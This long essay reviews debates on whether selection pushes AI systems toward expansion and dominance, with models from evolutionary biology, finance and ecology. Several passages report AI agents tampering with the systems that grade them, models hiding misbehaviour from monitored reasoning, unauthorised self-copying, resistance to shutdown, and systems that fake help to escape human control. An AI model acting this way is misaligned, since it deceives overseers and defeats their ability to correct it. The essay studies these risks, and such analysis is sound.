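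Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close AI development has come to an ecosystem. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests it. The new versions can be better at writing further versions. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that success in this system still depends mostly on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. An agent that does badly on them is unlikely to be picked as the basis for new versions, even if it would be good at surviving elsewhere. Boudry is right that people control the copying in this case.

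Müller and colleagues have a better argument about what breeders select for. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for bigger ears, which made neither harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because they have more of it. Boudry answers that decades of selection have given chess programs far more skill than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An AI agent that can write software, send messages and spend money has many more ways to affect the people in charge of it, so chess is a poor guide to agents. The example does support his narrower claim that ability can grow without any desire to dominate.

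PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, in July, with an answer from his opponents. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour instead of their inner workings, which makes rare disasters hard to catch. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that nearly all breeders in history judged animals and plants this way. This shows that breeding without understanding can succeed, but it gives little reassurance about rare failures, because a bad potato harms only those who eat it, while a bad AI model may be running in millions of places.

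They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that an AI system able to deceive people gains leverage over them, whether the ability evolved or came from training. The system might use that leverage to gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation, which would make an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive. He argues that a moth's false eyespots helped its ancestors leave offspring, whereas a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

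That last claim is too strong. Developers use test results to decide which models to release and build on, so a model that cheats on a test may well leave more successors. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Boudry expects laboratories to retrain models that behave badly, and they do. But Lo and Zhao also cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. So retraining can select for honesty or for better concealment, depending on what developers can see.

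Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without authorisation, and take this as evidence that the danger is near. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution has drawbacks too, citing the opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

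A ban needs some way of recognising what it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to enforce. They would have regulators check a whole AI deployment, including its memory and tools, for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
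- Something changes them, such as rewriting, further training or merging with other models.
- Some variants do better than others, whether the pressure comes from tests, users, markets or attempts to evade control.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of descent for system prompts, memories and model versions, much as breeders keep pedigrees. Rana and Singh would also forbid agents from some behaviour, such as acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. These rules are mostly yes-or-no, but many ordinary products already have several of the five properties to some degree, and the proposal doesn't say how much of each would be too much.

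### When helping people pays

A breeder who controls every copy can discard the systems that do not help. Lo and Zhao ask what happens when people's only power is to help some AI systems recover after a failure.

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. An instance's behaviour is called aligned if it provides a service to people, using a fraction *c* of its resources, and self-directed if it only makes more instances. Each lineage has an inherited policy, the share *f* of its instances whose behaviour is aligned. The model does not assume that the systems think about people or intend to cooperate.

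Most cycles are normal, and in these each self-directed instance produces *m* instances for the next cycle. With probability *p*, a failure such as a shared software fault or a power cut hits every instance at once. The number of instances that continue after a failure depends on the lineage's capacity to restore itself, *h_A*, and on how much people can restore, *h_H*. People help an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 they help only aligned instances, and at *s* = 0.5 they are equally likely to help either kind.

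The lineage's size is therefore multiplied by one of two factors each cycle:

normal cycle: *m* × (1 − *f* × *c*)

failure: *h_A* + *h_H* × [*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *s*)]

More aligned behaviour lowers the normal factor and raises the failure factor. Because the factors multiply over time, one near-total loss can cancel a long run of small gains, and a lineage may do best by insuring itself. Suppose that failures occur in 2% of cycles, that helping costs 10% of an instance's resources, that people target perfectly and that AI systems cannot restore themselves. A lineage that never helps then dies out at the first failure. A lineage that always helps survives, but it pays the full 10% in every normal cycle. Lo and Zhao's formula for the share that grows fastest in the long run is

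best *f* = *p* ÷ *c* − (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*) + *h_A* ÷ *h_H*] ÷ (2*s* − 1)

with anything below zero counted as zero and anything above one as one. Here it comes to 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 20%. After 100 cycles with two failures, a lineage in which 20% of instances help would be about 170 times as large as one of the same initial size in which all of them do.

The rest of the formula subtracts what a lineage can get without helping, because some self-directed instances receive help by mistake and some recover on their own. With the same 2% and 10%, the best shares are as follows.

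| How accurately people target help | AI cannot restore itself | AI capacity is 5% of human capacity | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15.1% | 10.2% | 0 |
| 95% | 14.6% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people target with an accuracy of about 85.5% or less, selection favours AI systems that give no help, even if those systems depend on people completely. Once a lineage's own capacity to restore itself reaches about 20% of human capacity, even perfect human accuracy is not enough to make selection favour helping. AI systems can therefore lose the incentive to help long before they can do without people.

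A lineage might cross the second threshold by investing in its own backup systems. Selection favours whichever investment yields more recovery per unit of resources, so the favoured policy switches abruptly from helping people to self-reliance once backup yields more. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, a lineage could also cross the threshold just by growing. A lineage whose own capacity starts at 5% of what people offer each instance would cross it if the AI population grew slightly more than fourfold, with no improvement in technology.

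Rewarding aligned instances in ordinary times changes the model's result more than anything else. If people give these instances extra resources, and the additional reward makes up for what they lose by helping, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps, however rare failures are. If people identify aligned instances with 95% accuracy and helping takes 10% of an instance's normal output, a reward of about 11% of that output is enough. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's case, with customers in place of dog breeders. It also shows that their case depends on people recognising help and continuing to reward it.

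People may stop targeting their help at the systems that helped them, because checking which ones did takes effort and even those who don't check can enjoy the benefits. Lo and Zhao compare people who target their help with people who give it at random. If the benefits reach both groups equally, those who target spend extra effort for no advantage, and their share of the population falls to zero. In the example with the 85.5% threshold, selection favours any aligned behaviour only if more than about 71% of people target perfectly while the rest help at random. Targeting can sustain itself only if those who do it receive enough of the benefit and enough people are already doing it.

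Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection among people, with generations of 25 to 30 years. That seems too slow to take literally when AI generations last a year or less. The same problem could arise much faster among companies. A firm that pays for careful testing has higher costs than a rival that reads the published results and spends nothing on testing.

The model also assumes that instances of one lineage act independently, which lets the lineage mix the two kinds of behaviour. If they all act together, selection favours complete alignment or none, and it favours alignment only if the lineage's own capacity to recover is even lower. Nobody has good estimates of the main quantities, especially how often shared failures occur. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, selection favoured enough aligned behaviour to sustain the human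 population in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% of normal output raised that to 36.4%. These figures depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities, but they show that the favourable result usually needs several conditions to hold at once.

### If people keep, share or lose control

If people keep control of copying, Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to have the traits that developers, customers and regulators select, which need not include a tendency to expand. Drexler expects much the same but warns that people may select systems that flatter and manipulate them. Müller and his co-authors think control helps only if it is very tight. They want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute.

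Tight control can backfire if people judge badly. Lo and Zhao give an example in which people cut the copying of any system they judge to be self-directed, and misjudge one system in ten. Helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking help reduces it by 15%, and copying itself outside human control reduces it by 20%. If the cut is below about 12%, systems that ignore people grow fastest. Between about 12% and 56%, helpful systems do. Above that, systems that fake help grow fastest, because they always escape the cut while helpful systems sometimes receive it by mistake. If people never misjudged, the 56% limit would disappear, so better judgement helps more in this example than a larger cut.

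Control is already shared in one sense, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its parameters. Müller and his co-authors say that this looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for docility, but platforms that later use the model may favour versions that hold attention, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, just as countless medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan. Since people want different things, he expects many varieties of AI and no general drift toward dominance.

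His reply is convincing for traits on which people's tastes differ, but less convincing for traits that help a system spread no matter who is choosing. A hobbyist and a criminal may want different things from a model, but both will find it easier to copy if it is cheap to run, and both may keep using it if it is hard to give up. Being cheap to run is harmless in itself, but being hard to give up is closer to what Hendrycks fears. Shared control also makes accurate targeting harder in Lo and Zhao's model, because anyone who helps systems at random lowers the average accuracy that all lineages face.

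The two sides largely agree about what could happen if people lose control. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, given a source of variation and many generations. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight over a walled factory and the winners are copied. Boudry even thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

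Attempts to remove feral AI systems could make them hardier. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that humans exterminated several species of large animals, but answers that those animals had no defenders like the capable AI systems that would oppose feral ones.

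The effects of domestication might last for a while. In simulations by Lo and Zhao, the share of aligned behaviour averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after people gave up control, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 20% and 48%. In those runs, people still favoured helpful systems when restoring them. If people instead restore systems at random, and being helpful reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per generation, a fully aligned type shrinks to about 8% of its former size relative to a fully self-directed one over 50 AI generations. Much then depends on whether AI systems still need people to recover from failures. If they cannot restore themselves at all, they cannot drive the human population to zero in the model, because the AI population also shrinks when there are fewer people to restore it.

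Boudry and Friederich also raise the possibility that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would choose which of their features to keep and which successors to build, as human developers do now, rather than leave their evolution to blind selection. The AI systems would then be the breeders, and whether their successors expanded would depend on the breeders' goals.

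## The case that expansion comes from foresight, and what spending on a goal costs

If expansion comes from foresight, planners with almost any goal would gather resources and prepare for rivals, even if none of their predecessors ever had to compete. So if AI systems came to choose their own successors, their goals might matter less than one would expect.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gives an early version of this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire more space, time, matter and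 usable energy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of these.

Omohundro also explains why selection might do little to shape such systems. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller could pay for one trip after another and never end up better off. Evolution and markets select against a weakness like this only when a competitor is already exploiting it. A system that can examine and rewrite itself would look for every weakness a competitor might exploit and fix those that didn't take too many resources to fix. A population of such systems could therefore start expanding in its first generation.

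They would also have reason to protect their goals. An agent that loves books would do great harm, by its original standards, if a malicious edit made it burn them. If agents protect their goals well enough, their copies will share those goals, and selection will have no variation in goals to act on.

The argument is weaker for goals that are easy to satisfy. A robot whose goal is to win a single game needs only a board, an opponent and a few hours. Omohundro's robot expands because it can always play more games, just as Flint's money-maker can always have a higher bank balance. The argument is also only about what a planner will try to do, and many planners fail.

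### Gathering first and choosing later

If almost every planner gathers resources, competition might not favour any particular goal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examined this possibility in 2019 and called it the strategy-stealing assumption. In general terms, an agent with any final goal can gather resources as well as its rivals by copying their methods. Christiano was thinking of people competing with an AI system whose goals they do not share. He assumed that whatever the AI system did to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much influence, which they could decide later how to use.

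The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some games, an extra move on the board can never hurt a player. The second player in such a game cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

In Christiano's main example, AI systems with unwanted goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued in 2017 that people could divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1% and using the same strategy as the AI systems. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI systems, so people should expect to keep 99% in total. For example, if the AI systems make money by investing, each group can make the same investments and keep the profits.

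The argument works better for a majority than for a minority, because an agent can gain influence by helping others who share its values, and a minority has fewer such others to help. Christiano considered the assumption a plausible default rather than a proven result, and listed eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people might not learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend. If every highly capable AI system had the goal of making paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

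### What spending 1% a year costs

The assumption treats gathering resources and using them as separate activities. An agent with a goal will eventually want to use some of its resources for that goal, while a rival that never does can reinvest everything in gathering more.

Suppose two agents earn the same annual return. One reinvests all its wealth, and the other spends 1% of its wealth each year on its goal. If they start out equal, then after *t* years:

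spender's wealth ÷ saver's wealth = 0.99^*t*

The ratio halves in about 69 years. It falls to a tenth after 229 years and to a hundredth after 458. The rate of return does not affect the ratio, because it multiplies both agents' wealth equally.

The spender can still get richer. With a return of 3%, its wealth grows by about 1.97% a year and reaches 3.8 times its initial level after 69 years, while the saver's reaches 7.7 times. But if both need something in fixed supply, such as land, the saver can outbid the spender for more and more of it.

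If the spender can wait, the gap disappears and it can do more for its goal. Spending 1% every year, it would have spent a total of about 1.5 times its initial wealth over those 69 years. If it saves everything instead, it stays level with its rival throughout. It can then spend 3.8 times its initial wealth all at once and still have as much left as if it had spent 1% every year.

This requires a goal that can wait. Someone who wants to feed hungry children this year cannot invest the money until 2095. In Christiano's version of this problem, the AI uses all of its 1% to influence the distant future, while people use only a tenth of their 99% that way. The AI then has 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence instead of 1%. He considers this a one-time advantage, which the majority might partly reverse by taxing savers.

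The competition also has to end eventually. If the agents are still rivals in year 69, the gap opens again as soon as one of them starts spending regularly. An agent that has to keep up with its rivals forever can never start regular spending, so it behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to grow.

### A race with a finish

Shulman imagined a race between the Locusts and the Eudaimonians, a civilisation devoted to happy lives. That race ends. He argues that the Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start using resources for happy lives.

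Until then, their only extra burden is the instructions telling their self-copying probes to later change what they do. The probes would need enormous databases for navigation and manufacturing anyway. Shulman suggests that the instructions might add a billionth to the data, and that the data would be a small part of a probe's mass, so the probes might travel only a trillionth slower. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be less than four light-days behind. Dust collisions and uneven distances between stars would cause bigger delays.

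The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so both civilisations can reach only those within some billions of light years. Without this limit, even a difference in speed of one trillionth would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

The estimate of a trillionth is a guess about machines nobody has built, and the conclusion depends on the slowdown being very small. If the probes were 0.1% slower, then after 10 billion light years they would be 10 million light years behind, about four times the distance from Earth to the Andromeda galaxy.

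Shulman expects machines' values to change much less than those of Hanson's colonists, because machines can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors. In a comment on the post, Hanson accepted that patient colonists could keep a large share of the resources if they controlled much of the initial frontier and competed as hard as everyone else. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

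Another commenter raised the more serious objection that if settled star systems have to keep most of their resources for attack or defence, the Eudaimonians may never reach the stage at which they can spend resources on happy lives.

### Which investors end up with the wealth

Economists have studied a similar question in markets, where they can state the assumptions exactly. In 1953, Milton Friedman appealed to natural selection to defend the theory that firms maximise profit. He argued that businesses that act like profit maximisers gain resources and expand, however their managers make decisions, while the rest lose resources. Lawrence Blume and David Easley named this kind of claim the market selection hypothesis. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys the attempts to test it with formal models.

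In their own model from 1992, traders do not need to plan. Each trader follows one rule for how much to save and another for how to divide the savings among bets on what will happen next. Prices depend on everyone's bets. If one trader's rules give that trader's share of total wealth a higher expected growth rate than anyone else's, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader wins by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing the savings among the possible events in proportion to their true probabilities.

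An example with a biased coin shows why those proportions win. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, a winning bet pays double, and each trader splits all of its wealth between bets on heads and tails in every round.

| Share bet on heads | Average return per round | Wealth after six heads and four tails, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 4% | 1.22 |
| 90% | 16% | 0.05 |

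The trader who bets 90% on heads has the highest average return by far. But that average depends on rare long runs of heads, and in a typical sequence the trader loses nearly everything. In a real market the odds would shift as wealth changed hands, but they would shift for everyone, so the traders' relative wealth would follow the same path. This is a problem for the premise that systems which take more leave more successors, because a strategy can take more on average and still be almost certain to fail.

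In the 1992 model, a rational trader who dislikes risk more or less than the winning rule requires can also lose out, even to someone whose rule no rational person would choose.

Later models let traders plan how much to save as well as what to bet on. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if some traders have correct expectations and all are equally patient, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a wide class of economies. They assume that traders live forever, that total resources stay within fixed limits, and that traders can bet on every event that matters, which economists call having complete markets. When events in each period are independent, as in coin tosses, each trader has a survival index:

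survival index = ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor is the value a trader puts on consumption one period from now, relative to consumption today. With a factor of 0.99, the trader values next period's consumption 1% less than today's. The error in beliefs is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the true probability times ln(true probability ÷ the trader's probability). It is zero if the trader's probabilities are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that its consumption falls toward zero.

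Suppose a trader thinks the biased coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.99. The error is about 0.020, so the trader's index is about −0.030. A rival knows the true odds but has a discount factor of 0.96, so the rival's index is about −0.041. The better-informed trader vanishes, and prices settle at the wrong odds because the remaining trader believes them.

These results support part of the strategy-stealing assumption. The index includes a trader's patience, but not its attitude to risk or anything else about how its satisfaction depends on the amount consumed. In one standard version of the model, a trader with a discount factor of 0.99 consumes 1% of its wealth every period, the same share as the spender who falls behind by half in 69 years. Competition in these markets is therefore neutral only between goals that allow equal patience.

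The neutrality also depends on complete markets. Without them, a mistaken trader can end up with most of the wealth by saving too much. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two traders buy the same asset. One knows that it will double their money, while the other wrongly expects it to triple and so saves more. The accurate trader has half of their combined wealth at first and less than 2% ten periods later. The accurate trader could profit from the other's mistake if they could bet directly on the asset's return, but in this market they can only buy the asset.

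Another problem is that satisfaction matters again if total resources grow without limit. Traders who mind uneven consumption less are more willing to postpone it while the economy grows, and if growth is fast enough, one of them can take over despite having the lower index. Traders therefore still gain from being willing to wait. A civilisation spreading through space would be a growing economy until it ran out of space, so this case may be more relevant to expansion than the case with fixed limits.

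### Why profit maximisers fail

Traders in these models can lose nearly all their wealth and carry on, but a real firm goes bankrupt. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied firms with uncertain earnings that fail when they run out of capital. Each firm's manager decides how much to pay out and chooses among projects that differ in average earnings and risk. A profit-maximising manager tries to maximise the expected total of payouts, counting later payouts for less than earlier ones.

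Dutta and Radner assume that each addition to a firm's capital brings in less than the one before, so above a certain level the owners would rather have the money than leave it in the firm. To maximise profit, the firm pays out everything above that level as fast as possible. It therefore never builds up more than a limited reserve, and a long enough run of losses will ruin it. Dutta and Radner prove that every profit-maximising firm eventually fails, with probability one, and that the expected time until it fails is finite.

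Suppose a firm gains a million dollars in 60% of years, loses a million in the other 40%, and pays out everything above ten million. Because it never keeps more than ten million, ten bad years in a row will always bankrupt it. The chance of this in any given decade is only about 1 in 9,500, but it is certain to happen eventually. If the firm started with ten million and kept all its earnings, it would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. It could also pay its owners a steady income and still have some chance of lasting forever, provided the payments were smaller than its average earnings.

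Investors prefer higher returns, so in the model they refuse to fund a firm like that if there are enough equally productive firms at the top of the market to use all the available money. Only profit maximisers then get funding, and all of them eventually fail. Dutta and Radner think it is more realistic that firms' productivity varies and the best firms can offer higher returns than investors require. The managers of those firms can use the difference to build up reserves. If new firms keep arriving and some of them have a chance of lasting forever, the proportion of profit maximisers among surviving firms eventually falls to zero.

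"Eventually" can be so far off that the industry disappears first. Suppose ten profit maximisers enter a market each year and last 50 years on average, so that in the long run there are about 500 of them. If one firm that never fails also enters each year, the firms that never fail will outnumber the profit maximisers only after about 500 years, and profit maximisers will still make up about 9% of the total after 5,000 years.

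Other models give different results. In a 2002 paper, Blume and Easley found that if firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, only profit-maximising firms survive under reasonable conditions, although the economy as a whole can end up inefficient. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can outlast profit maximisers by being spiteful. For example, a price war that costs a firm one million dollars and its rival two million may leave the firm more likely to survive than the rival.

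Dutta and Radner's result counts against the idea that selection has no effect when firms have foresight. The profit-maximising firms in their model plan perfectly and can foresee bankruptcy, but they accept it because they give little weight to distant losses. Selection then removes them and leaves firms whose managers care more about survival. These firms accumulate larger reserves, but only as insurance against bad years.

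### Waste, and rivals that want only growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the strategy-stealing assumption in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He asks whether good values would remain competitive even if people could give AI systems whatever goals they intended. In that case, people who cannot do the most competitive work themselves might still have AI systems working for their values. Carlsmith thinks discussions of this question often confuse two problems.

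One problem is waste that everybody would prefer to avoid. In an arms race, two countries build large arsenals because each fears the other, although both would be better off with smaller ones. A race to settle space could be similar, with each civilisation burning most of what it finds to avoid falling behind. Suppose two civilisations each own 100 units of resources and burn 40 on speed, and their efforts cancel out. A binding agreement to stop would leave each with 40 more units for its own goal, even if one wanted happy lives and the other wanted paperclips. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, since nobody favours the waste and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

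The other problem is that a rival may not want to avoid the waste. Carlsmith uses Shulman's term "locust-like" for value systems that aim only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. A civilisation that wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would not do that without pressure from a rival. The agreement that saves 40 units offers locusts nothing, because they have no other use for the units. If locusts also like building weapons, they will refuse to limit those too.

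Whether negotiation is hopeless depends on what the locusts want. A civilisation that wanted as much territory as possible in the end, and did not care about speed, might accept a border that gave it the share it expected to win, since it would then have no reason to race. One that valued consumption and speed for their own sake would refuse. Carlsmith admits that his example is a slightly unfair test, because he gives the locusts a direct desire for what others would hope to negotiate away.

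Selection could make the example less artificial. Agents that value growth only as a means could gradually come to value it for its own sake, and those that did might compete better. Carlsmith thinks there could be pressure toward locust-like values even if nobody sets out to create them. Hanson's colonists change in a similar way, but Omohundro and Shulman expect the opposite from systems that protect their goals. The outcome therefore depends largely on how reliably agents can keep their goals fixed over a very long time.

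If agreement is impossible, the remaining way to stop locusts is to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful. People might ban creating them or limit how fast anyone can settle space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need some such restrictions, but they frighten him. A power strong enough to enforce them everywhere could become a tyranny or end growth and experimentation that people value. He also doubts that anyone could foresee enough to make the restrictions work.

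### Advantages that are hard to copy

Locusts are only the most extreme case in which strategy-stealing fails. It can also fail when an agent refuses to use methods that its rivals will use, since someone who won't lie or steal cannot fully copy a rival who does both. Carlsmith worries that the most competitive way to run an economy might involve a great deal of suffering. The success of liberal democracies over roughly a century is reassuring, but he considers it a small sample of the possible political systems.

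Recklessness can be an advantage for similar reasons. If a new technology doubles a civilisation's growth but might destroy the world, an agent that doesn't care about destruction will be more willing to use it. Agents that spend less time reflecting may also launch their space probes first. Christiano is less worried about recklessness than about many other failures, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident.

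An agent's goal also affects what it has to protect. An AI system that serves people has to keep them alive, so a rival that wants only paperclips can threaten to release a plague. Christiano points out that machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. If an AI system does whatever its owner wants, a rival can also manipulate the owner instead of attacking the system. The owner could guard against this by refusing to talk to strangers, but few people would want to live that way.

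Taylor's argument requires a symmetry between groups that threats can break. Agents with 1% of the world's resources could threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The majority could not copy this, because it would lose far more than the minority if anyone carried out the threat. AI systems with simple, explicit goals might also find it easier to merge into one efficient coalition, while the 99 groups of people had not yet agreed on how to govern themselves.

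None of this shows that good values usually lose. Carlsmith points out that anyone looking for a case where strategy-stealing fails can pick a rival that produces one, and that no value system is likely to match every conceivable competitor. A rival may have moral constraints or vulnerable dependants too. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Predicting which goals will do badly would require knowing which competitors are likely to exist and where they will meet.

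### If defence is easier than attack

An agent does not have to grow as fast as a locust if it can hold on to what it has. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80% chance that, in space, whoever reaches resources first will be able to defend them easily. Locusts would then keep the territory they reached first but could not seize everyone else's. The commenter estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value.

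The reasoning is that distances in space are so large that an attacker needs a great deal of resources to arrive in time and in force. But the commenter noted that the most efficient structures for using a star's energy might be easy targets, and a defender would then have to give up much of that efficiency to be safe. Another worry is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would spread and destroy everything it reached. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, ordinary defences would not help. Carlsmith, who does not claim expertise in the physics, is surprised by how confidently people predict the outcome of wars in space.

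Suppose an attacker has to outspend a defender by ten to one. Two neighbours with equal resources are then safe if each spends 10% on defence, which leaves 90% for their goals. If attacking takes no more resources than defending, each has to match everything the other might spend and may have nothing left for its goals.

Even a ten-to-one advantage for the defender does not last if the defender keeps falling behind its neighbour in wealth. If the defender spends 1% of its wealth a year on its goal while its neighbour saves everything, the saver is ten times as rich after 229 years, ignoring spending on defence, which is enough to cancel the advantage. The spender stays safe only if the saver's growth slows down, for instance because no unclaimed resources are left.

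## The case that competition can reward thrift and restraint as well as growth

Ecologists have been modelling competition for limited resources since the late 1920s, mostly among organisms that cannot plan. Their work gives reasons to doubt that taking and holding more resources generally leaves more successors, though not to doubt that selection is powerful. In their models, the winning traits depend on where a resource comes from, which competitors meet each other and what organisms give up to grow.

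Whether taking more of a resource today leaves less to take tomorrow depends on where the resource comes from. Macmillan's *Competition occurs when individuals experience limited resources*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of dead leaves that fall into a stream from the surrounding forest. Insects in the stream can eat nearly all the leaves, but the forest will drop just as many the next day. Prey animals are different because those that a predator eats cannot breed. Space on a rocky shore does not renew itself, so a place opens up only when its occupant leaves or dies.

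### Living on less

Suppose that algae in a lake compete for nutrients that wash in at a steady rate. A population of algae shrinks when nutrients are too scarce and grows when they are plentiful. LibreTexts' *Resource competition* describes the level in between, at which the population just maintains itself. Ecologists call this level R*, pronounced "R star".

A population that starts with plenty of nutrients grows and uses them up until their level falls to its R*, the lowest level on which it can survive. A second species with a lower R* can still grow at that point, and as it pulls the level down further, the first species starts to shrink. According to the R* rule, the species with the lowest R* for a limiting resource excludes all the others. The ecologist David Tilman developed the theory behind this rule in his thesis work, which also included the first experiment to show that such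 a theory could predict which species would win.

A standard equation for growth shows how a fast grower can lose:

growth rate = *b* × *R* ÷ (*h* + *R*) − *d*

Here *R* is the resource level, *b* is the maximum birth rate, *h* is the resource level at which the birth rate is half of *b*, and *d* is the death rate. Population growth is zero when *R* equals *h* ÷ (*b* ÷ *d* − 1), a formula that Utrecht University's *Competition* derives for several consumers of one resource. Suppose *d* is 0.2 a day for both species. The fast grower has *b* = 1 and *h* = 40, so its growth is zero at 10 units of the resource. The slow grower has *b* = 0.5 and *h* = 6, so its growth is zero at 4 units.

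| Resource level | Fast grower, change per day | Slow grower, change per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +51% | +27% |
| 28 | +21% | +21% |
| 10 | 0 | +11% |
| 4 | −11% | 0 |

In fresh water with 100 units of the resource, the fast grower pulls ahead, but its lead lasts only until the two populations have reduced the resource to 28 units. Below 10 units its population shrinks, and at 4 units it halves about every six days. The equation for shares still holds throughout, but crowding has reversed which species grows faster. Someone who measured the two species only during the first week would predict the wrong winner.

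The slow grower is thrifty because it needs little of the resource, but it does not show restraint. It leaves less of the resource unused than its rival would, and its lineage expands until it has the whole supply. The R* rule therefore counts against the idea that the fastest grower wins, but not against the idea that the winner expands. Similarly, in the simulated market that charged for tokens, the agents that used the fewest tokens had the most successors.

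An older conjecture, the maximum power principle, holds that competition favours whatever produces the greatest flow of energy. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, note that simple models support the R\* rule over this principle, but that nearly all of the experimental support for the rule comes from microbes, mainly bacteria and plankton. Outside the laboratory, competitive exclusion is often incomplete. Theory predicts that no more species can coexist than there are limiting resources, yet most lakes contain many times more species of algae than limiting nutrients. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson set out this puzzle in 1961.

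The winner can also change with the environment. In the example, both species have a birth rate of about 0.41 a day at 28 units of the resource, and above that level the fast grower has the higher birth rate. If storms or grazing animals raised both death rates above 0.41, both species would need more than 28 units to survive. The fast grower would need less than its rival, so it would have the lower R* and win. Frequent destruction therefore favours fast growth, because it stops the survivors from using up the resource.

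Changing the supply of a resource can have a similar effect. *Biological weed control via nutrient competition* (Tilman, Tilman and colleagues, 1999) suggests controlling dandelions by changing the nutrient supply instead of spraying herbicide. Dandelions do poorly when potassium is scarce, so a lawn with little potassium would favor their competitors.

### Viruses that use their hosts slowly

Fast consumption can also destroy the supply when the resource is alive. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria, multiply inside them and burst them open. Biologists call a phage rapacious if it uses up the local bacteria quickly, and prudent if it leaves more of them to multiply. When both kinds share a bacterial population, the rapacious phages infect the bacteria that the prudent ones have left. The result is a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more of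 a shared resource, although all would have more if they all took less.

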